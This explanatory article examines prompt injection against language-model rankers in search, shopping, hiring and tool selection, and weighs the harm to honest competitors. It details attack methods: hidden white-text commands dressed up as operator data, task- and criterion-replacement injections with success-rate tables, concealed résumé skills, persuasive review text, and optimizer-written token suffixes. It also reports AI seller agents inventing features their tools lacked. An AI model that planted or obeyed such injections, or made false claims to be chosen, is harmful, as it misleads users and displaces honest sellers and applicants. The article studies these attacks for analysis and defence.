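# Externalities of injection attacks in competitive ranking by language models

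## How language models rank competing entries and how an injection works

Many companies now use large language models to rank competing items, such as products for a shopper, web pages for a searcher, job applicants for a recruiter, or plugins for a chatbot. Each item is an entry, and its owner usually writes the text that the model reads to rank it. An injection is text that an owner places in an entry to steer the model's decision rather than to inform it. If the injection works, the entry rises, and because high positions are limited, some honest entry (one whose owner has used no injection) falls. Economists call this effect an externality, which is a cost or benefit that one party's action places on others who had no say in it, as when factory smoke dirties a neighbour's washing.

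*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested an injection attack on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an AI search system, by asking it to recommend a camera from web pages for cameras that do not exist. One page showed human visitors a product name and a clumsy sentence of praise. It also contained instructions to the model in white letters at font size 1, which look like blank space. These instructions named the camera as the best one to buy and told the model to mention no other and not to reveal the message. The researchers surrounded them with punctuation and labels that imitate a search system's own data format, so that they could pass for a command from the operator. When two similar cameras competed, Bing recommended the attacker's 2.5 times as often as the other. Before the attack it had recommended both every time, so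 the attack could only have created this gap by making Bing recommend the rival less often.

### From query to ranked list

A language model can't read a whole catalogue for every query, so a retriever, a program that needs less compute, first scores every entry against the query and keeps the few with the highest scores. The scores depend either on shared words or on a comparison of numerical representations of meaning. The system then adds the text of those entries to the model's context (everything the model reads before it answers), along with the query and the operator's instructions. The model scores the entries or compares them, and an aggregation step, often an ordinary sorting algorithm, turns those judgments into one ranking.

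Many systems add another model call that writes the answer from the top-ranked entries. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, built such a pipeline on Amazon product-search data. Their retriever passes ten products to a reranker, a language model that orders them. A generator then reads the top five and recommends three, so a product must get through all three stages to reach the shopper.

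Commercial systems follow roughly this plan. Google explains in its guide for website owners that its core search ranking retrieves pages from the index and its AI systems then review the information on them. The model also generates several related queries, which can bring in more pages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's shopping research reads retailers' product pages directly and avoids low-quality or spammy sites. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT lists merchants for a product using data from third-party providers or the merchants themselves. In both companies' systems, much of what the model reads comes from parties with a stake in the result.

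### Four ways to rank

The ranking step can take four forms. A model might have to rank four cameras, A, B, C and D, for a shopper who wants something light for travel.

In pointwise ranking, the model reads one camera at a time and gives it a score. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes two common ways to get that score: the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the entry fits the query, or the probability that it would generate the query after reading the entry. If A gets 0.7, B 0.4, C 0.9 and D 0.2, the ranking is C, A, B, D. The method often needs the model's output probabilities. Yin, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that some proprietary models do not expose them.

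Pairwise ranking shows the model two cameras at a time and asks which fits better. Four cameras make six pairs. If C wins three comparisons, A two, B one and D none, the order is again C, A, B, D. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation for long lists, since a hundred entries make 4,950 pairs. In practice, a system can use a sorting algorithm such as heapsort to select which comparisons to run, requiring far fewer.

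In setwise ranking, the system gives the model a small set, such as all four cameras, and prompts it to pick only the best. If the model picks C, the system removes C and repeats the prompt with A, B and D, and so on down the list. Each call compares more entries than a pairwise call does, which makes the method more efficient. *MemRerank* (2026), a system for personalised product ranking, uses a setwise ranker for that reason.

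In listwise ranking, the model writes out the whole order at once, such as "C, A, B, D". When a list is too long for one call, the system can run a tournament or use a sliding window. With a sliding window, the model orders the bottom few entries, then the window moves up with some overlap and the model orders the next few. An entry that the model ranks first in every window can move from the bottom of the list to the top.

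These differences matter once someone tampers with camera D's text. Under pointwise ranking, the model reads D's injection only while scoring D, so the scores of A, B and C don't change. Under the other three methods, the model reads the injection alongside the rivals' text, so the injection can also affect how it judges them. The injection is present in every comparison that includes D and can influence each one.

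### Why text in an entry can work as a command

A language model can't be certain which parts of its input are instructions from its operator, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and uses all of it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The operator instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. If the applicant has hidden a command in the CV to approve it, the model may carry it out.

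The title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which a hostile visitor types a database command into a form field. Programmers solved that problem by passing the visitor's text through a separate channel that the database never executes. A language model's prompt has no such channel. Developers can label the untrusted text or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, and both make an attack harder. But David C argues that these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) similarly notes that ranking instructions by source makes the model favor some over others but does not separate them.

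*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the weakness into two failures that occur when a model compares several documents. In boundary confusion, the model does not cleanly separate a document's content from instructions planted in it. In priority confusion, the model faces two conflicting sets of instructions and drops the criteria it started with. Fixing one failure may not fix the other, since a model could correctly recognize that a command is part of camera D's listing and still follow it.

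Shopping agents, which browse and buy on a user's behalf, face the same problem at every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, note that an agent's running history mixes the user's request with text from each page it has visited, and commands from either source compete to determine its next action.

### Commands, false data and persuasion

The hidden message on the camera page was an instruction injection, which gives the model a command. Qian and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the attacker replaces the task, so that the model looks for a planted marker instead of judging relevance. In the second, the attacker keeps the task but redefines relevance, so that the model still judges relevance but by the attacker's definition.

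Other injections contain no command and only feed the model false data. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds in real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. Some applicants had hidden an instruction in tiny type at the foot of a page, but far more had hidden lists of skills or invented experience in text the same colour as the background. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary résumé, while the software that extracts its text also picks up the hidden qualifications.

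Then there is persuasion, which needs neither a command nor any hiding. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, show a listing for an engine valve hose to which they had appended a review-style text that a language model had written and refined. It walks through a buyer's needs, recounts trials of several hoses, runs down named competitors and arrives at a verdict. The hose went from tenth place to first. They sort such writing into five devices:

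- appeals to authority, such as stacked certifications and endorsements
- social proof, such as inflated user counts
- scarcity and urgency
- comparative claims that denigrate rivals
- a guided narrative that leads step by step to "choose this"

These categories overlap. A testimonial about tests that never took place is both false data and persuasion. Persuasion also overlaps with ordinary advertising and with generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of rewriting content so that AI search systems cite or recommend it more often. A seller who adds a true statistic to a product page informs the model, while one who adds the hose text is mostly trying to persuade it. Many real listings fall between these two cases, which are separated by definition according to the seller's purpose, and the text doesn't show that purpose.

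Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not solve the problem, because a ranker is meant to let the content of entries influence its choice, and false or slanted content reaches it the same way as honest content. Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit commands worked best against search engines, but that wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors were enough to influence plugin selection without any command. Two years later, *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and found that plain ranking claims and planted lists generally worked better than commands. The two set-ups differ too much to establish a trend. One plausible reason for the contrast is that developers now train models to distrust commands in retrieved text. They can't train a ranker to ignore claims about products,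 because it uses those claims to rank them.

### What the attacker controls

In the standard threat model (what an attacker can and cannot do), the attacker controls only its own entry. Yu and colleagues let a seller rewrite or add to its listing, but not change the other listings, the shopper's query or the ranker. Wang and colleagues relax this slightly by also letting the attacker write product reviews, which on a real marketplace may appear on a competitor's page.

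Attackers differ more in what they can learn. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the seller can try a text on a ranker, see the result and revise it for up to five rounds. Caville and colleagues allow twenty. This is realistic for sellers on a public shopping assistant, who can query it all day. A job applicant usually gets one attempt and no feedback, so Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows only that automated screening is common.

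An injection can also work only if the entry containing it is retrieved. Google shows a page in its AI features only if the page is indexed and eligible for ordinary search. Nestaas and colleagues invented cameras that would never have appeared in a normal search, so they told the search engine to look on their own domain. Caville and colleagues fixed the set of sources in advance, so their results also cover only what happens after retrieval.

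How much an experiment misses by skipping retrieval depends on the injection, because adding text to an entry changes how well it matches the query. In their pipeline study, Yin and colleagues put injections into products that had ranked tenth of ten, then reran the search from the start. About one in five products dropped out of the retriever's top ten. Blunt commands did worst, with only 59 percent of those products staying in the top ten, because the added boilerplate was unrelated to the product and weakened the match. Products with fluent promotional text written by a language model mostly stayed, probably because the text was relevant to what the shopper searched for. A success rate from an experiment that skips retrieval therefore overstates the danger of crude commands in particular.

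### Rivals who can also attack, and two measures of damage

More than one competitor can use these methods. If two camera makers can each inject, they may face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by attacking whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all attack than if none do. As an invented example, suppose each maker sells 50 cameras a week through the AI system when neither attacks. If one attacks alone, it sells 70 and the other sells 20. If both attack, the recommendations become so poor that some shoppers leave, and each maker sells 35. Each maker sells more by attacking whatever its rival does (70 instead of 50, or 35 instead of 20), but when both attack, each sells 15 fewer than if neither had. This result depends on total sales shrinking. If all the shoppers stayed, the two attacks would cancel out, and each maker would sell 50 again but would have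 spent money on the injections.

Researchers measure how well an injection works by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the injected entry gets the place the attacker wanted. That place varies between studies. In their study of rankers, Yin and colleagues inject an entry that the model had passed over and count a success when the model then prefers it or ranks it first. Yu and colleagues count a success when the injected entry is in the top three. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each paper defined success.

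The quality of the resulting list needs a different measure, usually nDCG@10, which scores from 0 to 1 how well relevant entries fill the top ten places. Each entry has a relevance grade, and the entry in place *i* contributes its grade divided by log₂(*i* + 1), so lower entries count for less. The score is the sum of the ten contributions divided by the sum that the best possible order would give. If only one camera in the catalogue suits the shopper, the list scores 1 if that camera comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it drops out of the top ten.

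An injection can succeed for the attacker without changing nDCG@10. This happens when it lifts one useless entry over another, or when it swaps two cameras that suit the shopper equally well. In the second case, the maker of the camera that was moved down may have lost the sale.

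## Who loses when an injected entry rises

The harm that an injection does to an honest entry is the entry's expected payoff without the attack minus its expected payoff with it:

harm to entry *i* = E[payoff of *i* without the attack] − E[payoff of *i* with the attack]

The payoff is whatever the owner wants from the ranking, such as profit on sales or a job interview. The definition uses expected values because a ranker's output varies from run to run and with the order of the entries. If one applicant's injection lowers another's chance of an interview from 30 to 25 percent, the second applicant is harmed, even though nobody could later prove that the injection was the reason this person didn't get an interview.

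An injection can harm honest entries in three ways. Displacement occurs when an honest entry drops only because another entry moved above it. Interference occurs when an injection changes how the model evaluates an honest entry in the same input. Finally, users who get bad recommendations may stop trusting the ranking and leave, which would shrink the market for every entry.

### Displacement in a list of four

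Suppose a ranker puts four cameras in the order A, B, C, D, and shoppers' attention falls off with rank as 1/log₂(1 + rank), the discount used in nDCG. The maker of D then adds an injection that lifts D to the top, so the order becomes D, A, B, C.

| Camera | Exposure before | Exposure after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.631 | −0.369 |
| B | 0.631 | 0.5 | −0.131 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.431 | −0.069 |
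| D | 0.431 | 1 | +0.569 |

The three losses add up to 0.569, which is the amount D gained. The total loss would equal D's gain under any set of exposure values, because the attack only changes which entry gets which place.

The values determine who bears the loss. Here A bears about two thirds of it. If shoppers looked only at the top place, A would bear all of it. Exposure may well be that uneven when an AI agent reads the list instead of a person. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites measurements in which a product's position affected shopping agents 8 to 10 times more than variation in quality and price did.

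When an injected entry rises in a ranking, the loss is spread across many competitors if each place matters, but falls heavily on a few if they are competing for a prize. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten equally qualified applicants after adding a sentence of self-promotion, but no new qualifications, to one résumé. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini moved it up by 0.6 places when the sentence praised the candidate and by 2.4 when it gave a command. Ties were not allowed, so under DeepSeek the other nine applicants must have fallen by about four places in total, or just under half a place each on average.

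Suppose an employer interviews the top three applicants, and an injected résumé rises from sixth to second. The applicant who was third loses the interview. The applicants who were second, fourth and fifth also move down one place, but this doesn't change whether they get an interview.

### Interference

Under pure displacement, the honest entries keep their relative order. If B ends up above A after D's attack, the injection has probably changed how the model judges them. Interference can also lower honest entries without reordering them, as in the camera test by Nestaas and colleagues, where Bing could have kept recommending both cameras.

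Even an irrelevant entry can shift a model's judgment of the rest. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They asked it to classify short texts, mostly customer queries, and then added an option from an unrelated subject. The new option took at most 0.1 percent of the probability, yet it typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.2. Odds of two to one, for example, could become roughly 2.4 to one or 1.6 to one.

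In the same test on two other models, the odds barely moved for the one that scores each option separately, as a pointwise ranker does. For the one that reads all the options in its prompt, the odds typically changed by a factor of two to three. This suggests that the risk comes from reading entries together, but the results don't measure how much an attacker could achieve, because none of the added options was an injection.

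The aggregation step can have a similar effect even if the model's judgments don't change. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied leaderboards that compute a rating for each language model from pairwise preferences. Including an unrelated family of models moved some models by as many as four places relative to the rest.

### Lost trust

If D's attack makes the recommendations bad enough for 10 percent of shoppers to leave, D's exposure is 0.9 instead of 1, so its maker still gains 0.469. The three honest cameras then lose a total of 0.725, up from 0.569. Total exposure falls by 0.256, and D's share of that loss is only 0.1. If D's maker considers only this change in exposure, it would stop gaining from the attack only if more than 57 percent of shoppers left.

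Evidence on this channel is indirect. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets in which ten real data tools competed to answer an AI buyer's questions. The buyer chose among the tools by reading their descriptions. An AI seller agent could rewrite each description every round, and its only instructed objective was to be selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on the products or accounts in the questions, so they knew which choices would succeed.

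When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they claimed many features that their tools lacked and copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. The buyers' success rate on questions about Amazon products fell from 89 percent to about 30, close to the 28 percent expected from picking at random. Tang and colleagues compare this to George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good goods from bad and a good product earns nothing for its quality.

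All ten sellers were rewriting at once, so a single attacker would presumably do less damage. The buyers also could not leave the market, so the experiment did not measure trust. Still, a user whose assistant did no better than chance would have little reason to keep using it.

### What is transferred and what is wasted

Displacement moves sales from some competitors to another, so the four camera makers' combined profits don't change, even if the maker of A loses sales. The net loss to society comes from the worse choices users make, the resources that go into attack and defense, and the value lost when users leave.

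Rivals can lose a lot while users lose almost nothing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications. They added a sentence to one product in each pair, calling it a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. GPT-4o recommended that product in all 144 trials. Without the sentence, each product would get about half the recommendations in a balanced test like this one, so the rival lost all the business it could have expected, while the shopper still got an equivalent product at the same price.

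They then raised the price of the product with the sentence, and GPT-4o kept choosing it until it cost about 13 percent more, or $17 on a $130 item. A shopper who follows that advice overpays, but the $17 goes to the seller, so it too is a transfer. The injection causes waste only when the product is worse for its user or costs more to make than the one it displaces.

The loss to users grows with the gap in quality between the injected entry and those it passes, while the loss to rivals depends on the places they lose. In a second test, Baxi and colleagues mixed five applicants with ten years of experience and five with only five years. A sentence styled as a hidden command moved one of the less experienced applicants up by 6.5 places on average under DeepSeek-V3.2. If the model would otherwise have put the experienced group first, the others would average eighth place, and such a rise would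 take one of them nearly to the top, which would hurt the employer as well as the other applicants.

Tang and colleagues found the same split in their markets. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the descriptions on Amazon, the most capable tool's share of choices fell from about 63 percent to 21 percent. Nearly all the choices it lost went to other capable tools, and buyers succeeded as often as before. A platform that monitored only user outcomes would have missed the most capable tool's loss.

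Average measures of ranking quality hide the loss in the same way. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) found that small text edits moved individual items substantially, while system-wide nDCG and recall (the share of relevant items retrieved) usually fell by a few percentage points at most. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) measures how far the best item falls and how far the worst one rises, as well as overall error. The best item's fall is a closer measure of the harm to an honest competitor, but it leaves out competitors in the middle of the list.

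An older argument in economics addresses the cost of attacking. People will spend resources to win a transfer of money or to avoid paying it. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) describes this as the conversion of transfers into social costs, and credits Gordon Tullock with the idea. In a 1967 article, reprinted as *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 2008), Tullock noted that studies of monopolies and tariffs had found surprisingly small social costs. Those studies treated the money that passed from one group to another as a mere transfer, and left out what people spent to win it or avoid paying it.

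If a unit of exposure is worth $1,000 a week, the maker of D would pay up to $569 a week for the injection, and the other three together would pay up to $569 a week to prevent it. None of that spending would improve the cameras. An injection may take only as long as writing a sentence, so most of the waste could well come from filters, manual checks and rewriting by rivals who want their places back. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) includes a model of college admissions in which every applicant spends effort and all end up with the ranks they started with.

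### The objection from honest advertising

Honest advertising takes places from rivals too. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested legitimate ways to rewrite content for AI search, such as adding a structured summary at the top. That method moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places with GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers note that any such gain necessarily means a loss for others. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), changing one product's description raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points at other sellers' expense when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer. If an injection is wrong because rivals lose places, a good product description seems to be wrong too.

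Economists distinguish two kinds of external harm. Jacob Viner separated them in 1931, though he wrote of economies rather than externalities, and Laffont's *Note historique sur les effets externes* (1975) follows the two lines of research that resulted. A technical (or technological) externality reduces what someone can produce with the same resources. If pollution falls on a winery's grapes, for example, the winery gets less wine from the same inputs. A pecuniary externality reduces only someone's profits. If a Burger King opens near a McDonald's, the McDonald's can make as many burgers as before but sells fewer. Both examples come from *A Tale of Two Externalities*.

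By this definition, displacement is pecuniary, because the maker of A can still produce the same cameras. Interference is closer to the winery, because the model now rates the same honest listing lower, although the comparison holds only if we count a fair reading as one of the seller's inputs. Lost trust more clearly resembles pollution, because it damages something that all the sellers use.

Economists don't normally treat a pecuniary loss as a market failure, because such losses are part of how competition serves buyers. If diners move to Burger King, they presumably prefer it. John Stuart Mill made a broader version of this argument in *On Liberty*. He wrote that whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from the loss of others, and that the losers have no right to be protected from that loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

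An injection displaces rivals for a reason unrelated to what users want, so the displacement lacks its usual justification. A ranker orders entries by its best estimate of how well they suit the user. A true statement about battery life can improve that estimate, so when it moves a rival down, the user can expect to benefit. A command to rank D first contains no evidence about D. It lifts D above cameras that the model had estimated to be better, so by the model's own estimates, the rivals' loss leaves the user worse off too.

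The model's estimate may be wrong. If D is the best of the four cameras, the injection corrects a mistake. But the makers of bad cameras can write the same command, so tolerating it would not help shoppers find good ones.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

This test works well for hidden commands and invented facts but badly for persuasion that contains no instruction, because the same text can both inform buyers and steer their choices. In most of the markets where the sellers in Tang and colleagues' study exaggerated only mildly, the rewritten descriptions helped buyers identify the capable tools, even though the sellers had been told only to get chosen.

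The effect on rivals also can't be used to tell which kind of text caused it. Buecheler and colleagues found that, at equal prices, a neutral factual sentence won nearly every choice, as the best-seller claim did. Their effects differed only when the price rose, and GPT-4o stopped choosing the product with the neutral sentence at a premium of about 2 percent. The researchers also compared a product that 9 out of 10 buyers keep with one that 1 out of 10 buyers returns. Both wordings state the same fact, but the first was worth a premium of 22 percent. A rule against text that shifts choices without adding information would therefore prohibit some ordinary, truthful wording.

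Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness as the criterion instead. That permits the favourable wording and excludes invented endorsements, but it doesn't cover commands, which are neither true nor false. *GEO-Bench* (2026) uses purpose, with a language model judging whether a description contains content meant to influence a ranking system rather than to inform a buyer. This covers commands, but the judge has to guess the purpose of persuasive text.

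Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear boundary between ordinary search optimization and exploiting the model. Traditional search optimization encourages site owners to match their pages to what people search for, and models also tend to favour text that closely matches the user's request. A shop that describes its phones as "the best and cheapest" may be following ordinary advice, exploiting the model, or both. To decide, a platform might have to check whether the claim is true.

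In some markets, a platform can check sellers' claims. Tang and colleagues compared each seller's claims about a data tool with a real output record that the seller had seen. They counted 4.7 unsupported claims per description from the Gemini sellers on Amazon, against at most 0.8 from any other model. This comparison was possible because a data tool either returns a field or doesn't, but a platform can't check in the same way whether a camera "takes stunning travel photos".

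## How easily pairwise, setwise and listwise rankers are manipulated

A few lines of injected text can make many language models reverse their choice between entries in more than 90% of trials. The rate depends on the model, the ranking method and the kind of injection. Qian and colleagues published the best-known tests in 2025, and newer models seem less likely to follow injected commands than the models they tested. Yin and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026, found an error in one of them, and added a test of how the attacks affect a whole ranking.

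### One injection among two or four passages

Both studies used TREC-DL, a pair of web-search benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 in which people graded how relevant short passages are to a query. The researchers built pairs of passages, or sets of four, with different grades, and had the model rank them with no injection. They then added an injection to a passage that the model had not ranked first and had the model rank the passages again. They counted the attack as a success if the model now ranked that passage first. Each combination of model, ranking method and injection got up to 4,096 trials. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that a preference for the passage shown first would not distort the result.

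Since the injected passage had always lost the first time, every success also took first place from a passage with no injection.

The researchers tried both of Qian and colleagues' instruction injections, one that replaces the task and one that replaces the criterion of relevance. To replace the task, an attacker needs some knowledge of the system, because the command has to fit the form of answer the ranker expects, such as one letter or a full list. Replacing the criterion works with any form of answer, so Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

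The table gives the success rates, rounded to the nearest percent, that Yin and colleagues measured on the 2019 data with the injection at the end of the passage. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criterion | Setwise, task | Setwise, criterion | Listwise, task | Listwise, criterion |
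|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 55 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 71 | 95 | 91 | 93 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Under pairwise and setwise ranking, an attacker who picked the better of the two injections would have succeeded at least 73 percent of the time on every model. Listwise ranking looks safer against task replacement but gives little protection against criterion replacement, which succeeded in more than 97 percent of trials on five of the eight models that Yin and colleagues retested.

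Even the apparent resistance of listwise rankers to task replacement might reflect the wording of the injection as much as the ranking method. Yin and colleagues found that the original listwise injection contained an error that made models return unusable answers. After consulting Qian and colleagues, they corrected the text and used the new version for the figures above. The correction made its wording differ from the pairwise and setwise versions, so they left it out of their later comparisons.

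The percentages also count only trials with usable output. With the corrected task injection, Llama-3.3-70B returned a usable list in 2,919 of 4,096 trials, compared with 4,043 when the injection replaced the criterion. Counting unusable lists as failed attacks lowers the task injection's success rate from 55 to 39 percent. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that other entrants are better off, because an unusable list doesn't rank the honest entries either.

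Otherwise the two studies agree well, with pairwise and setwise results differing by less than 6 percentage points on average. But the gaps are much larger for some small models. On Qwen3-8B, criterion replacement under setwise ranking succeeded 62 percent of the time in the original study and 84 percent in the repeat. Yin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the computing set-up. The near-100 percent figures for large models look reliable, while those for small models could be off by 20 points.

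A high success rate in single comparisons also doesn't guarantee a place at the top of the final list. Suppose a pairwise ranker compares an injected entry with each of 99 rivals and the entry wins 95 percent of the time. It beats about 94 of them and finishes around sixth. That is a large rise for an entry that belonged at the bottom, but it might still miss a recommendation limited to three products.

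### Size, placement, length and architecture

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate, and Yin and colleagues broadly confirmed this. In Google's Gemma-3 family, task replacement under setwise ranking succeeded 8 percent of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 56 percent against the one with 4 billion, and about 95 percent against those with 12 and 27 billion. This is likely because obeying a command inside a passage takes the same skill as obeying the operator's ranking instructions. The smallest Gemma model had little of this skill and ranked passages far worse than a simple word-matching program, so its resistance to injection was of little practical use.

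The pattern has exceptions. Criterion replacement succeeded against Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 75 percent of pairwise trials, but against the next size up in only 3 percent. It also succeeded less often against Gemma-3-27B (71 percent) than against Gemma-3-12B (92 percent).

One of Qian and colleagues' own tests suggests the opposite. They took ten popular queries, retrieved the top ten Google results for each, and put an injection at the end of the page that the model had ranked last. Llama-3-8B then moved the page up by 2.1 to 4.7 places on average, depending on the wording of the ranking prompt. The larger Llama-3-70B moved it up by only 0.75 to 2.25 places. The test covered only ten queries, but it used full web pages, and on average neither model moved the page close to the top.

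The position of the injected text matters more than Qian and colleagues suggested in the original study, which called the weakness independent of position. In their own pairwise ranking results for Qwen3-32B, the attack's success rate fell from 95 percent with the text at the end of the passage to 59 percent with it at the start. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop. Most models showed little difference under pairwise ranking, but under setwise ranking, placing the text at the end often raised the success rate by 10 to 20 points.

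Longer documents seem to dilute an injection. Yin and colleagues added four specialised datasets and found the highest success rates on DBpedia, where entries average 50 words. Rates were lower on biomedical texts averaging 161 words, and lower still on arguments averaging 292. But they were lowest on a set of scientific claims and abstracts averaging 214 words. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because its relevance grades are cruder, just yes or no. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so the comparison supports dilution but doesn't establish it. A better test would pad the same documents with neutral text.

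Attack success differed most between architectures. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they process each word using only the words before it. Flan-T5, an older Google model, is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the whole input in both directions before the decoder starts to write. Across both injections and both placements, attacks on the two Flan-T5 models succeeded only about 3 percent of the time on average.

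The Flan-T5 averages leave out listwise ranking because Flan-T5 never produced a valid list, with or without an attack. Yin and colleagues include listwise trials in the other models' averages, which makes the contrast look smaller than it is. On pairwise and setwise trials alone, Flan-T5-Large averages 3 percent, while Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, averages 70 percent.

It is less clear why Flan-T5 resists injection. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces the influence of whatever comes last, and that Flan-T5's training may have taught it to notice text that doesn't fit its surroundings. It may also be poor at following unfamiliar instructions, including an attacker's, which would fit its failure to write a list. It still ranks well. Without attacks, the larger version scores 0.69 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Mixture-of-experts designs,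 which activate only part of the model for each word, gave no protection.

### What happens to the whole ranking

An attack can succeed without changing the quality of the list, so Yin and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer to measuring harm to honest entries. BM25, a standard retriever that scores passages by the words they share with the query, supplied 100 passages per query. A language model then reranked them by the setwise method, comparing four at a time, and heapsort combined its choices into a ranking. The researchers added injections to every passage that human graders had marked as irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged.

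| Model | No injection | Task, end | Task, start | Criterion, end | Criterion, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The figures are nDCG@10 scores on the 2019 data. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.729 to as low as 0.074, leaving almost nothing relevant near the top. BM25's own order scores 0.506, so under attack the system would have done much better without the language model. The average over all 15 models fell from 0.66 to 0.29. That includes the two Flan-T5 models, whose scores didn't fall, and the smallest Gemma, which already scored very low before the attack. The average for the other twelve fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

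The setwise method helps to explain why the collapse is so complete. A relevant passage moves up only if the model picks it from a set of four. Suppose 30 of the 100 passages are relevant and the other 70 carry an injection. If sets formed at random, a relevant passage would face at least one injected rival about 98 percent of the time, and the success rates above show that the injected passage usually wins.

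This result doesn't show how much an honest seller loses when one rival cheats, mainly because the test makes most of the setwise ranker's input hostile. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to know which retrieved passages are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which will rarely happen in practice.

A higher success rate also does not always mean a larger ranking loss when whole models or datasets are compared. Attacks on Flan-T5 sometimes succeeded, but too rarely to lower its scores. A weak ranker can be easy to manipulate and still lose little, because its original ranking was poor. The clearest example is the specialised dataset DBpedia, where attacks succeeded more often than on TREC-DL but reduced ranking quality less.

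Neither measure identifies the individual losers. The loser is obvious in a pair, but in a set of four the success rate records only that the injected passage took first place, not what happened to the other three. nDCG@10 adds up the whole top ten, so very different outcomes can have similar scores. Suppose two equally relevant entries rank first and second. If an attack pushes one out of the top ten and leaves the other first, the score falls from 1 to 0.61. If it moves them to second and fifth, the score falls to 0.62, almost the same, although in the first case the entire loss falls on one owner.

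The published results also don't separate displacement from interference. That would require reporting whether the uninjected passages kept their relative order. Listwise rankers output the full order, so in principle the data already exists.

### Injections written by an optimizer

A person can read the commands in these tests and recognise them as an attack. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds less obvious text to the end of a product description, one token at a time. The program needs access to the ranker's weights, the model's learned values. At each step, it uses them to estimate how every possible next token would affect the chance that the ranker ranks the product first and how natural the text sounds. It shortlists 512 tokens, calculates both quantities exactly for each, and picks one with some randomness to avoid getting stuck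 on a choice that only looks good locally. The program gives naturalness more importance when the model is confident about which word should follow.

The method was tested on lists of ten books, cameras or coffee machines. In random order, a product with no injection should average about place 5.5. After the program had added 30 tokens, the average was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the product category and on which of four small open models did the ranking. The 5.5 is calculated rather than measured in a control, so results near the upper end may show no effect. The attack also worked better when the program aimed for natural text as well as a high rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average place was 3.7 with both aims and 5.0 with rank alone.

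Most attackers can't see a commercial model's weights, so they must write the text against an open model and hope it works on the commercial one. Text written against Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on three other small open models. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average place was 5.76, no better than chance. Xing and colleagues say they do not claim to reliably compromise closed rankers.

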